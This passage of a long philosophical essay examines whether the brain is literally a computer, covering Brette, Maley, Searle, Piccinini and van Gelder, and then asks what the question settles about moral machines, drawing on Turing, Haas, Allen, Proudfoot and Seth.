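where *V* is the distance from the resting level and τ is a constant, say 10 milliseconds. According to this equation, *V* falls smoothly to about 36.8 per cent of its starting value after 10 milliseconds. A digital program can't follow a smooth curve exactly, so it moves in small steps of length *h* and multiplies *V* by (1 − *h*/τ) at each one. With steps of 1 millisecond, it reaches 0.9¹⁰, or about 34.9 per cent, an error of roughly 5 per cent. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, it reaches 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 36.6 per cent, and the error falls to about half of one per cent. Smaller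 steps bring it closer still, at the cost of more computing.

Brette (2022) argues in *Brains as Computers* that a neuron's membrane doesn't perform the calculations used to model it. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe how a neuron's voltage changes as it fires. A program can solve them step by step, but the voltage in a real neuron doesn't change by following those steps. In the same way, a computer can use the laws of planetary motion to predict eclipses, but that doesn't mean the solar system is running an algorithm. Maley likewise holds that a digital computer approximating an analog computation does something fundamentally different from the analog machine.

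Tiny errors in simulating a complicated system may grow until the simulation and the original are doing different things. But whether a neuron fires depends partly on chance, so even a perfect copy of the nurse's brain might soon diverge from the original. For many purposes, it would be enough for a simulation to give the answers she might well have given the daughter, about as often as she would have given them, even if it couldn't predict exactly what she will say this evening. Nobody has come close to simulating a human brain this well, and nobody knows how much detail it would require.

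Whether a simulation does what the original does depends on what it simulates. A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths, and a program that simulates one also multiplies, but a program that simulates a kettle doesn't boil water. If engineers could simulate the nurse's brain well enough to get her answers about sleeping tablets and insulin, people who think deciding is a computation that any suitable material can perform would expect the program to decide too. People who think deciding depends on the brain's own physical processes could accept all its answers and still think it only simulates deciding, as the kettle program only simulates boiling.

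## Whether "the brain is a computer" is a fact, a theory or a metaphor

Simulating neurons with a program doesn't make the brain a computer, just as simulating a kettle doesn't make the kettle one. Both sides of a 2022 exchange accepted this, but they disagreed about what would make the brain a computer, and so about whether people who call it one are stating a fact, proposing a theory or using a metaphor.

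Blake Richards, a neuroscientist, and Timothy Lillicrap, then at the AI company DeepMind, argued that the brain is literally a computer. The neuroscientist Romain Brette replied in *Brains as Computers*.

### Two definitions

Richards and Lillicrap begin with how people use the word. Computer scientists apply it to quantum computers, analog computers and computers made of DNA, none of which works like a laptop. According to Richards and Lillicrap, these are all physical machinery that could in theory compute any computable function, which means any function whose values some algorithm can work out. Their argument has four steps:

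1. In computer science, a computer is physical machinery that could in theory compute any computable function.
2. The brain is physical machinery.
3. The brain could in theory compute any such function. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program that a laptop can run. Real neural circuits can also presumably do whatever artificial neural networks can, and mathematicians have proved that artificial networks can compute any computable function.
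4. So the brain is literally a computer.

The words "in theory" set aside limits of memory, time, noise and energy, which laptops have too. The words "any computable function" exclude things like a thrown ball. Someone could throw a ball to find the shape of the computable curve it follows, but nobody could use it to work out a tax bill.

Richards and Lillicrap say that academics outside computer science usually use "computer" to mean a human-made device that takes in data and processes separate symbols one step at a time. Brains work in parallel and keep acting on the world that supplies their data, so by this definition they aren't computers or even much like them. Richards and Lillicrap conclude that each camp is right by its own definition. They recommend that researchers drop the quarrel and say which definition they are using.

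Brette rejects this division. He thinks that ordinary speakers and computer scientists both use "computer" for a programmable machine, where a program is a set of explicit instructions that fully specifies the machine's behaviour in advance. His argument runs as follows:

1. A computer is a thing that someone can program.
2. If the brain is literally a computer, it must contain a program, separate from the machinery that executes it, and there must be a way to change that program arbitrarily.
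3. Nobody has identified such a program in the brain, or anyone who could change it.
4. So there is no good reason to think that the brain is literally a computer.

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield would have denied the third step, because he thought the mind programs the brain. But he also thought that mind and brain are separate, which few neuroscientists now believe. Evolution is another candidate for the programmer, but it selects among random changes and doesn't write instructions. Or the program might be the strengths of the synapses, which the brain rewrites as it learns. Brette objects that a living brain continually rebuilds itself, not only its synapses, so no part stays fixed to serve as the hardware. Learning also follows its own rules and can't install just any program. A cat can't program itself to play chess, even if somebody able to rewire its brain at will could make it play.

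### The heap of parts

Brette objects mainly to the words "in theory" in the rival definition. He imagines an endless heap of electronic components. For any computable function, someone could in theory assemble a circuit from the heap that computes it, but the heap is not a computer. To turn it into one, an engineer would have to add machinery that builds the right circuit on instruction, and the result would be programmable. Brette thinks the argument from neural networks makes the same mistake, because neurons could form a network for any given function, but a brain is not a machine that assembles neurons on instruction.

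Richards and Lillicrap could reply that a brain, unlike the heap, is already assembled. They would then need a version of the mathematical result for a single fixed network. One exists, but it requires storing an unlimited memory in the exact activity of a few artificial neurons. To store 60 binary symbols this way, one neuron's activity has to be accurate to about one part in 10¹⁸, and real neurons are far too noisy for that. Laptops also have limited memory, but an engineer can add more without changing how the laptop works.

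The argument from pencil and paper is better. A nurse can follow a written procedure for long division, or for almost anything else, using paper to extend her memory. Brette accepts that an educated person who does this is literally, though trivially, a computer, but he doesn't accept that brains, cats or young children are computers. Anyone who can follow arbitrary instructions is also programmable, so the nurse with her paper satisfies both definitions.

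This agreement doesn't settle much, however. Nobody doubts that people can compute, and some did it for a living before there were machines to do it. Computationalists make the bolder claim that the nurse's brain also computes when she recognises a face or reaches for a cup. Brette describes this as the claim that all cognition is a kind of unconscious calculation, and he thinks it needs evidence. The dispute is therefore not only about definitions, because two people who agreed on all of them could still disagree about whether recognising a face consists of steps like those in long division.

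### What a slide rule does

Maley replied in the same year that both definitions mistake features of some computers for features of all computers. A slide rule can multiply but can't alphabetise a list, so it is not universal, and nobody can program it. Yet people have used slide rules to compute for centuries. If a slide rule computes, a brain could compute without being universal or programmable.

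He also explains why computer science can't settle the matter alone. Number theory can't by itself determine whether the number of clouds in a photograph is prime, because it doesn't define where one cloud ends and the next begins. Similarly, the theory of computation describes what computers can and can't do, but not which physical objects are computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* likewise treats the relation between abstract and physical computation as a question outside the mathematical theory.

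Under Maley's test, the claim that the brain computes could turn out to be false. This would happen if the brain had no representations, or if the mechanisms that handle representations also responded to properties that don't represent anything.

This makes the dispute depend on what a representation is, and Maley acknowledges that researchers disagree about that. In his moth example, a nerve responds to how loud a bat's call is, but a window pane also vibrates more as a noise gets louder. Presumably only the nerve's firing represents loudness, because the moth uses it to choose a manoeuvre. Brette adds that representations can be correct or incorrect, so somebody has to explain what would make a pattern of neural activity incorrect.

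### Searle's wall

John Searle had argued 32 years earlier that the whole question is badly formed. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, distinguished this argument from his Chinese room. The Chinese room concerned whether running a program is enough for understanding. Now he asked whether anything runs a program at all, apart from somebody's treating it as doing so. He reasoned like this:

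1. Textbooks define computation as the manipulation of symbols.
2. No physical property makes something a symbol. Voltages can serve as 0s and 1s, but so can cogs, water or trained pigeons.
3. Things are therefore symbols only because somebody uses or interprets them as symbols.
4. So nobody could discover that the brain is a digital computer in the way that people discovered that the heart is a pump.

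Searle added that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules would have the same structure as the program.

Turing's wheel shows how the trick works. It clicks through three positions, A, B and C, unless someone holds it with a lever. Over four seconds, the free wheel goes through A, B, C and A again. A wall also passes through four states in four seconds, all slightly different because its molecules keep moving. If we label these states A, B, C and A, in that order, the wall has gone through the same sequence as the wheel.

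But the wheel's table has six entries, and the wall matches only the three in which nobody touches the lever. If someone had held the lever during the second second, the wheel would have stayed where it was. The labels don't determine what the wall would have done in that case, since nobody chose them until the wall had finished. A stricter definition could require a computer to go through the right states under other inputs too.

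Searle expected this reply and thought that a stricter definition could probably stop walls from running WordStar. He still held that somebody has to assign the symbols, just as a naturally occurring object shaped like a chair doesn't function as a chair until someone sits on it. He therefore wrote that the claim that the brain is a digital computer "does not get up to the level of falsehood", because it has no clear sense. When he later restated the argument in The New York Review of Books, he allowed that someone might yet give the claim a clear sense.

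If Searle is right, computation can't explain how the brain works either. He wrote his address on a computer that simulated a typewriter, but the simulation doesn't show that typewriters work by running word-processing software. A laptop also needs a user to interpret its symbols. Searle asks who would interpret the brain's symbols if the brain computes, and he accuses cognitive scientists of tacitly assuming a homunculus, a little person inside the head who reads the results.

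Those who say the brain is a computer usually reply that the little person inside it can be replaced by stupider ones. Several who only add can replace one who multiplies, and many who only change a 0 to a 1, which a simple switch can do, can replace those who add. Searle answers that even at the simplest level, something has to make the switch's positions count as 0 and 1.

Searle has a point about labels. Some electronic gates give a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If "high" stands for 1, such a gate computes "and". If "high" stands for 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same gate computes "or". But the gate combines its inputs in a regular way whatever anyone calls them, and nothing similar is true of the wall and the wheel. Searle's argument therefore gives more support to the view that the choice of labels depends on an observer than to the view that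 all computation does.

### Functions without an observer

Piccinini tries to say what separates the gate from the wall. In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, he rejects the mapping view, on which a system computes if some computational description maps onto its physical states. He agrees that this view makes nearly everything compute, and he thinks that it still does so with added conditions about causes and about what would have happened. He builds his mechanistic account in stages:

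- A mechanism is a system of organised parts that perform functions.
- A function is a contribution to the goals of organisms. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helps to keep the animal alive, and a pocket calculator's function is arithmetic because people want sums done.
- A computing system is a mechanism with the function of manipulating "vehicles" according to a rule that is sensitive to differences between parts of the vehicles. A vehicle is a physical variable whose values can enter the system, change there and leave.

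*Review of Physical Computation* quotes a fuller definition from his 2015 book, which requires the vehicles to be medium-independent, meaning that the rule can be stated without mentioning what they are made of. Michael Rescorla, reviewing the same book in *Physical Computation*, contrasts this with digestion. A stomach's function is to break down particular chemicals, and nothing else would count as digesting them.

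A wall may have the function of holding up a roof, but not of manipulating vehicles according to a rule, so it doesn't run WordStar. The brain may well have that function, if neural signals are as independent of their medium as Piccinini thinks, because processing them helps the animal survive. Nobody has to assign the function, since a moth's nervous system helps it escape a bat whether or not anyone observes it.

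Piccinini also argues that if computation always needed an outside mind to interpret it, minds couldn't be computational, because each interpreter would need another. This won't persuade Searle, who would agree that minds aren't computational. The moth example is harder for him to dismiss, because he counts pumping blood as something that hearts really do. If hearts can have functions without an observer, nervous systems presumably can too.

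Searle could still say that people read goals into nature, and Piccinini concedes that some part of a function may depend on the observer. Piccinini's account may also count many things as computing. When a reader asked whether simple enzymes would qualify, he replied that some people think bacteria compute and that this is an empirical question.

A more important gap is that Piccinini's account of computation doesn't explain meaning. It doesn't require representations, so a machine that alphabetises meaningless strings of letters counts as computing. Maley denies that someone who moves meaningless letters around is computing. Even if Piccinini is right that the brain computes, his account doesn't explain how a thought about insulin comes to be about insulin, which he treats as a separate project.

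The account also has some internal tension, because it explains what a system does by describing its parts, yet a medium-independent computation is the same whatever the parts are. Rescorla doubts that mechanistic descriptions add much to computational models of the mind. Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, argues that the account fails on medium-independence. Piccinini has since changed his approach and now defends, with the engineer Neal Anderson, a "robust" mapping account, which sets stricter requirements for how a physical process must match a computational description.

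### The steam-engine governor

Tim van Gelder, a philosopher, asked in 1995 what cognition might be if it isn't computation, and answered with a device from the steam age. A steam engine speeds up when its load falls or its steam pressure rises, but a factory needs it to run at a steady speed. A computational solution would follow a list of steps:

1. Measure the speed of the engine.
2. Compare it with the desired speed, and return to step 1 if they match.
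3. Measure the steam pressure.
4. Calculate the change in pressure needed, and the adjustment to the throttle valve that would produce it.
5. Adjust the valve and return to step 1.

James Watt's centrifugal governor regulates the engine's speed without any of these steps. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. As the spindle turns faster, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms closes the valve. This lets in less steam and slows the engine. When the engine slows, the arms fall and the valve opens again.

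An equation describes how the arms move:

d²θ/d*t*² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/d*t*

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, *n* is the gear ratio between engine and spindle, *g* is gravitational acceleration, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* depends on friction in the hinges. The first term gives the outward effect of the spin, the second gives the pull of gravity, and the third gives the damping.

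If the engine held a constant speed, the arms would settle where the first two terms cancel out:

cos θ = *g* / (*l*(*n*ω)²)

Arms half a metre long settle at about 44 degrees from vertical when the spindle turns 50 times a minute, and at about 60 degrees when it turns 60 times a minute. Below about 42 turns a minute they hang straight down. In a working engine, though, the arms move the valve, which affects the speed, so the angle and the speed keep changing each other.

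Van Gelder argued that the governor neither follows steps nor uses symbols. He also denied that the arms' angle represents the engine's speed, because each continuously determines the other and "representation" is too simple a word for that relation. He proposed that minds may also be dynamical systems, whose states change continuously according to equations. One of his examples was James Townsend and Jerome Busemeyer's model of decision-making, in which a person's preferences rise and fall over time until one is strong enough to produce a choice. *Brains as Computers* uses the governor to make the narrower point that a feedback system needn't run an algorithm.

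The governor shows that a device can do a job that seems to call for calculation without calculating step by step, so it is risky to infer an algorithm from clever behaviour. The governor may still compute, though. The angle of the arms varies with the speed, and the linkage uses the angle to set the valve, much as the moth uses its nerve's firing rate. The philosopher William Bechtel replied to van Gelder that the angle does represent the speed. If he is right, the governor looks like a small analog computer by Maley's test.

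The governor also does nothing like remembering a promise or planning next week's shifts. People can think about absent things, which a system that only responds continuously to what is present may be unable to do.

The definitions classify these devices quite differently.

| | Could compute any computable function | Programmable | Manipulates representations | Has a function of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
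| Laptop | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Slide rule | no | no | yes | arguably |
| Heap of components | yes, according to Brette | no | no | no |
| Watt's governor | no | no | arguably | unclear |
| Brain | yes, according to Richards and Lillicrap | no, according to Brette | yes, according to Maley | yes, according to Piccinini |

### Telegraphs, prisms and guns

Matthew Cobb's 2020 history *The Idea of the Brain* traces how scientists have repeatedly compared the brain with the technology of their own time. *Metaphors We Live By* (Gomez-Marin, 2022) summarizes this history. Descartes thought that the brain moved the body hydraulically, by sending "animal spirits" through the nerves. Clocks later replaced fountains as the comparison, and after the discovery of animal electricity, scientists compared nerves to wires and the brain to a telegraph. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Society for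 the Philosophy of Information, 2013) reproduces a passage in which Searle remembers adults assuring him as a child that the brain was a telephone switchboard.

The history of comparing the brain to machines such as the switchboard is a better reason for caution about the computer comparison than for predicting that it too will be abandoned. Some of the old comparisons were partly right, since nerves do carry electrical signals. The computer comparison is also harder to refute, because a switchboard is a particular machine, whereas "computation" covers anything from moving cogs to pulses in a chip. For the same reason, it may be less informative about the brain.

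Gomez-Marin objects to ending the discussion with "it is just semantics". He follows the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argued that people think in metaphors as well as speak in them. A scientist who thinks of the brain as a computer will look for codes and stored data, and may not look for other things.

Gomez-Marin suggests trying other images, such as a prism, which separates colours already in the light, or a radio, which receives a programme it doesn't make. The brain might likewise filter thoughts rather than produce them, an idea he connects with William James and Henri Bergson. Brain damage doesn't refute this, since a damaged radio also distorts its programme. But anyone who compares the brain with a radio has to say where the broadcast comes from, and he doesn't. His general advice is more useful than this example. He says that all such images are wrong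 if people take them literally, but that each can be useful within its own area.

In *The brain is a computer is a brain*, Baria and Cross (2021) ask whom the comparison helps and whom it harms, leaving aside whether it is accurate. They point out that neuroscientists call the brain a computer to explain it, while technology companies explain or sell their products by suggesting that the computer is a brain. Baria and Cross fear that calling the brain a computer makes people seem simpler than they are, and that calling the computer a brain makes machines seem wiser than they are.

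They think calling the brain a computer would still be dangerous even if it were literally true. One could truthfully call a gun a hole-puncher, but an institution shouldn't promote that description if people start using guns to punch holes in paper.

Baria and Cross describe a case at Stanford Medical Center, where hospital administrators got access to COVID-19 vaccines before front-line staff. The administrators blamed an "algorithm", which was a fairly simple formula that a few people had designed. Staff gathered in the lobby and swore at the algorithm. The case shows how a technical word can draw anger away from the people who made a decision, but calling a formula an "algorithm" is not a claim about brains. The experiments on wording that Baria and Cross cite also concern other metaphors, such as crime as a "virus" or a "beast". Calling machines brains could plausibly lead people to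 trust them too much, but the evidence they give for this is indirect.

### Useful whether or not it is true

Writers still treat the claim as one a proof could refute. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) assumes that any two experiences a person can tell apart must correspond to different physical states of the brain. It then argues that specifying a lifetime of such experiences takes more information than the brain is estimated to hold, and concludes that the brain as currently understood can't be a classical digital computer. But if the brain produces all those experiences, and each needs its own physical state, the brain must have enough states. The shortfall might only mean that the estimate of its capacity is too low.

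*Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) distinguishes the metaphor from what it calls strong computationalism, the claim that the mind *is* a computational system. Evidence that the metaphor is useful may not be evidence for the stronger claim.

Richmond (2022) argues in *How Computation Explains* that neuroscientists have little to gain from deciding whether the brain counts as a computer, because that is a question of classification and classifying is mostly not their aim. He thinks the notion of computation mainly gives them tools from computer science and engineering for studying the brain, especially for modeling its processes. Scientists can judge whether those tools work without first agreeing on what a computer is.

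Research on vision provides an example of such a tool working. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to know how a system could describe natural scenes economically. They had a program look for a set of small elementary pictures, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, that could be added together in different strengths, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, to rebuild patches of photographs. The program tried to make this quantity as small as possible:

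Σ(patch − Σ*a*ᵢφᵢ)² + λΣ*S*(*a*ᵢ)

The first part measures the error in the rebuilt patch, summed over its pixels. The second part is a penalty that grows as more of the elementary pictures are used, and λ sets its weight. The program arrived at short edges, each with its own position and angle. Many neurons in the first visual area of the cortex respond to edges like these, although the program had no information about neurons. This suggests that the neurons respond to edges because edges are an efficient code for what animals see.

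The explanation could be right even if the brain never runs a program. Evolution and experience might have produced the same efficient code by a different process, much as Watt's governor keeps an engine's speed steady without calculating anything. The finding is stronger evidence for using computational ideas in neuroscience than for the claim that the brain is literally a computer.

The same ideas can also mislead. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists simplify the brain by comparing it with artifacts, especially computers, which people can explain at separate levels. A programmer looking for a mistake in a payroll program can ignore the electrons in the chip because engineers designed the chip to make that possible.

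Nobody designed the brain to keep its levels apart in this way. A neuroscientist who models memory as the storage and retrieval of data may leave out hormones, blood flow and the continual replacement of proteins in the synapses, treating them as mere hardware. Chirimuuta accepts that models must simplify, since no one could study a brain without leaving most of it out, but she warns against assuming that the omitted details make no difference to how the brain works. A model's success in predicting results under controlled laboratory conditions makes that assumption easy to make, but doesn't show that the assumption holds elsewhere.

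## What the brain question settles about moral machines

A digital model of a nurse's brain would leave something out even if it included her hormones and blood flow, because it would change in small steps where her brain changes smoothly. In 1950, Turing considered the objection that no digital machine could therefore behave like a nervous system. He accepted its premise, writing that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", meaning one that jumps between clearly separate states, as his wheel does. A small error about the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse the neuron sends on.

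Turing answered that a judge in the imitation game can't use the difference between a continuous nervous system and a discrete machine, because she sees only typed answers. He also thought the contrast was less sharp than it sounds. Strictly speaking, everything moves continuously, and even a light switch passes through positions between off and on that people can usually ignore.

### Getting pi slightly wrong

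Turing illustrated his answer with something simpler than a brain, the differential analyser, an analog calculating machine. A digital computer can't predict exactly what an analyser will print when someone asks it for π, which is about 3.1416, but it can give the right sort of answer. Turing suggested that it choose at random, with probabilities such as these:

| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
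|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Suppose these are the analyser's own probabilities, and a judge sees one answer and has to say which machine printed it. If the digital computer always printed 3.14, she could call every 3.14 digital and every other answer analog. She would always be right about the computer and would be right about the analyser 45 per cent of the time, or 72.5 per cent overall if each machine is equally likely. With ten answers from the same machine she would hardly ever be wrong, because the analyser would print 3.14 ten times in a row only about once in 400 attempts (0.55¹⁰).

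But if the computer draws its answers with the probabilities in the table, no strategy gets her above 50 per cent. Asking again doesn't help either, as long as the analyser's errors are independent. If a worn gear makes the analyser err in the same direction all day, the computer has to imitate that too, perhaps by drawing one answer in the morning and staying close to it.

The same method could work for a moral question. Suppose that on evenings like this one, a nurse would tell the daughter to ask her mother in 80 per cent of cases, say something vaguer in 15 per cent, and give the secret away in 5 per cent. A care robot could answer in those proportions, and in different proportions for a question about insulin. Finding the right proportions for every question might be hopelessly difficult, but not because brain processes are smooth.

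Turing's answer protects the test from the objection, but it doesn't show that a machine that passes is a moral agent. In his own example, the analyser works out π, while the digital computer draws lots from a list written by somebody who already knew π. A robot that drew lots in the same proportions as the nurse's answers would likewise answer as she does, without weighing the resident's trust against the danger to her health. Turing's answer depends on two machines being able to differ inside and still give the same answers, so matching answers can't show that they are alike inside.

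Turing allowed for something similar about free will. In a 1951 broadcast that Proudfoot discusses, he said that people might really have free will even if no one could tell from their behaviour. In that case, a machine that imitated a person would be "a mere sham", however good the imitation. Alternatively, the feeling of free will might be an illusion, and he didn't know how anyone could decide between the two. If people do have free will that doesn't show in behaviour, and responsibility requires it, then no imitation game could show that a machine is responsible.

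### Two arguments with a premise missing

People who expect moral machines often start from the brain and reason like this:

1. The human brain produces moral judgements.
2. It does so by computing.
3. Another machine could carry out the same computation.
4. So another machine could make moral judgements.

Steps 1 to 3 of the same-computation argument could all be true and step 4 false. The nurse's brain computes, but it also burns sugar, regulates her body and gives rise to feelings, and her moral judgements may depend on those things too. The argument also needs the premise that carrying out the right computation is enough for judging morally.

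David Chalmers defends a general version of this premise, which he calls computational sufficiency. As Proudfoot explains, he combines it with the thesis that computation provides a general framework for explaining thought and behaviour. Someone can accept that computation explains how the nurse reaches her verdicts and still deny that it is all there is to judging. Searle would deny this, as would anyone who thinks moral judgement requires feeling. Brette doubts step 2, and Milinković and Aru would accept step 3 only for machines with the right physical dynamics.

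"Moral judgement" must also mean the same in step 4 as in step 1. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* observes that people have come to understand "thinking" as a computational process, separate from thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom. We can call a phone smart, for example, without meaning that it is wise. If "moral judgement" came to mean only the production of verdicts, step 4 would be easy to accept, but it would no longer cover everything the nurse does.

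Other people rule moral machines out from the start. Big Questions Online's *Can Machines Become Moral?* mentions some who do so on the ground that robots can't be intelligent or conscious. An argument about the brain can seem to support them:

1. The brain is not a digital computer.
2. The machines that might pass a moral Turing test are digital computers.
3. So those machines cannot be moral.

The argument that a computer can't be moral because it is a different kind of thing from a brain assumes that nothing can be moral unless it works the way a brain does. During heart surgery, a machine can keep a patient's blood moving even though it doesn't work the way a heart does. Moral agency may not be like pumping blood, but anyone who argues this has to name something that the brain does, morality requires, and a digital machine can't do. Turing would have rejected the assumption, since he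 allowed that a machine might think very differently from a person.

### Moral thought as learning from reward

A successful computational account of moral thought would be good support for step 2 of the same-computation argument. In *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, the philosopher Julia Haas looks for one in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. She starts from the problem of turning insights about human norms and values into a form that engineers can build into machines, which she calls the translation problem. She proposes studying human moral thought with the principles of reinforcement learning, then using the resulting psychology to design machines that can pass the moral Turing test.

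In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the agent keeps an estimate *V* of what each action is worth and corrects it after every reward *r*:

*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

Here α, say 0.1, determines how quickly the agent learns. Haas's agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. Economists often study this trade-off with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

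Suppose the agent offers half and the other player always accepts. The reward is 5 each time, so *V* rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.95, and approaches 5. Offering two euros would let the agent keep eight, but if people refuse such offers half the time, its average reward is 4, so an agent rewarded only with money will learn to offer half.

This agent is fair only as long as unfair offers earn it less. If people start accepting nine low offers in ten, offering two euros brings in 7.2 on average, and the agent will learn to offer two. A designer could prevent this by subtracting half a point for every euro of difference between the shares. An accepted offer of two euros is then worth 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 5, or 4.5 on average, and the agent keeps offering half. A tester could tell the two agents apart by changing how often people refuse, even though both behaved identically at first.

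In *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, Burr and Keeling compare two types of machine learning with the two processes that some psychologists find in moral reasoning, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. A "model-free" learner relies on the values it has already given to actions, while a "model-based" learner predicts what an action will lead to. When someone thinks of pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people on the track, the horror could come from a stored value, and the thought of the five people could come from a prediction.

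Turing had also experimented with teaching a machine by reward and punishment. He described a reward as a signal that makes the machine more likely to repeat what it has just done, and pointed out that this doesn't presuppose any feelings. He thought rewards could be only part of the teaching, because the number of rewards and punishments limits how much a pupil can learn if it has no other source of information. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine to produce about a billion situations. If the right answer in each could differ independently of the others, a teacher with only a "like" and a "dislike" button would have to press them about a billion times. Teachers avoid this by also using language, and pupils by generalising from one case to others.

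According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, Haas's work suggests that if evidence supports her view of the mind, people could revisit the assumption that artificial agents can't have moral cognition. But her argument in *Passing the Moral Turing Test* is about passing the test, so it doesn't depend on computational sufficiency. Her agent could learn to treat people fairly whether or not it judged anything. Showing that it also cared about fairness would require computational sufficiency as an additional premise.

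### Judgement without rules

In 2011, Allen doubted that intelligence is fundamentally a computational process. He thought research on dynamical systems, networks, statistical learning and the biology of development had undermined the idea of the mind as a digital computer. In his view, it showed that abstract algorithms working on separate symbols with fixed meanings can't capture how flexibly intelligent creatures behave.

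He accepted something close to both premises of the different-kind argument but still thought it necessary to work on machine morality. The same research had made computers better at simulating intelligent agents, and he expected those simulations to control more and more machines.

Allen hoped for "functional morality", meaning sensitivity to the ethically relevant features of a situation. He left "full" moral agency, which involves reflecting on oneself, to science fiction. To show why sensitivity matters, he described a car that won't start if the driver has been drinking. A breathalyser wired to the ignition treats all such drivers alike. A better system could distinguish someone who just wants to get home from someone who had a couple of drinks with dinner and now has a four-year-old in the back who urgently needs medical help. It could let the driver override the lock and record that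 the driver had taken responsibility. Engineers can build such a car whether or not the brain is a computer.

Allen's criticism of fixed symbols also applies less well to language models. They run on digital computers, but they represent a word as a long list of numbers that changes with context.

In an online discussion of the essay, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy objected that a moral machine needn't follow principles at all. He holds that what is appropriate in one situation may be inappropriate in a slightly different one, and that no rules seem to determine when this happens. People who understand negligence, for example, can recognise it case by case without general criteria. Allen replied that he had some sympathy with this view and regarded principles such as "maximize overall well-being" as rules of thumb.

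Turing answered a general version of the argument that computers could never manage moral judgement because they follow rules and it does not. He agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights, which might one day show red and green together. But he distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a human body. People could lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still be subject to complete laws of behaviour. Similarly, a neural network's weights govern how it responds, although none of them is a precept such as "keep secrets".

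Failing to find laws of behavior by observation does not show that there are none. Turing wrote a small program that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

Dancy himself was open to machines with moral judgement. He suggested that networks might learn from cases, much as children do under guidance, and that people might then transfer what one machine learned directly to another. Engineers now do this whenever they copy a trained model's weights.

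### A brain that computes and a mind that doesn't

Proudfoot uses Turing's remarks to argue against computational sufficiency. On her response-dependence reading, whether something thinks depends partly on how observers respond to it, so no inner process, whether digital or analog, serial or parallel, is enough for thinking. She argues the same about free will. Turing also called the brain a computing machine, and to reconcile this with his other remarks, she concludes that he took the brain, but not the mind, to be computational.

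Her objection differs from Searle's. He held that an observer helps determine whether a machine computes. She reads Turing as saying that observers help determine whether a machine that computes also thinks.

Proudfoot's conclusion requires more than the criterion of thinking she finds in Turing. Doing well in the game is only one way to meet that criterion, and having the right computational structure could be another way to qualify as thinking. To rule out the computational route, she has to show that nothing thinks without the right response from observers. She relies partly on Turing's 1948 remark about our own state of mind, but that remark is about what people regard as intelligent, and a computationalist can agree with it. On Wheeler's reference-fixing model, the property that observers respond to might even be computational.

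Proudfoot also quotes Turing's comment that once people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they no longer regard what it does as thinking. It would be strange if the nurse's decision to keep a secret stopped being a moral one because a neuroscientist had traced its causes. Proudfoot could reply that the neuroscientist isn't an average observer, but she would then need to give a reason to trust the observers who know less.

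Even if Proudfoot is right, her argument doesn't count against moral machines. It removes a premise on which the same-computation argument depends, but a robot with digital chips could still get the right response from observers, whatever the nurse's brain is like.

### Feeling and a living body

Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, rejects the view that computation is sufficient for consciousness. He argues for a form of biological naturalism, in which consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. In his view, conscious AI is unlikely on the current path of development, but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

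Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* gives one reason to take seriously the idea that being alive matters to consciousness. Some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. This makes the simulation harder to build, but it counts against the possibility of a conscious simulation only if simulated metabolism can't do whatever real metabolism does that matters for consciousness.

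Since Seth's thesis is about consciousness, someone who wants to apply it to morality has to connect the two, for example with Véliz's claim that only a being that can feel can act for moral reasons:

1. Acting for moral reasons requires feeling.
2. Only living things can feel.
3. The care robot is not alive.
4. So the care robot doesn't act for moral reasons.

None of these premises is about whether the brain is a computer. The argument would be unaffected even if the nurse's brain were a computer in every sense anyone has proposed.

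In a later essay, which won the 2025 Berggruen prize, Seth makes a weaker claim than premise 2, that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation". If this claim replaces premise 2, the conclusion about the robot is only probable too. The title of Gardels (2026), *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, states the point without Seth's qualification.

The replies to Seth mostly concern which features of life matter. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes his defence of biological naturalism but thinks he is probably wrong to rely on an ambitious form of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and corrects its errors. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, doubts that most of the properties Seth discusses are unique to living systems. If they aren't, engineers might give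 them to a machine that isn't alive. *Diverse Intelligence* argues that it is very unlikely anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of, and cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials as one reason.

A commenter in the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really adds, just as a simulated slide rule multiplies. The example applies to consciousness only if feeling is more like adding than like boiling water, which is the point in dispute. Another commenter would like to extend the example to consciousness but hasn't seen a compelling argument for doing so.

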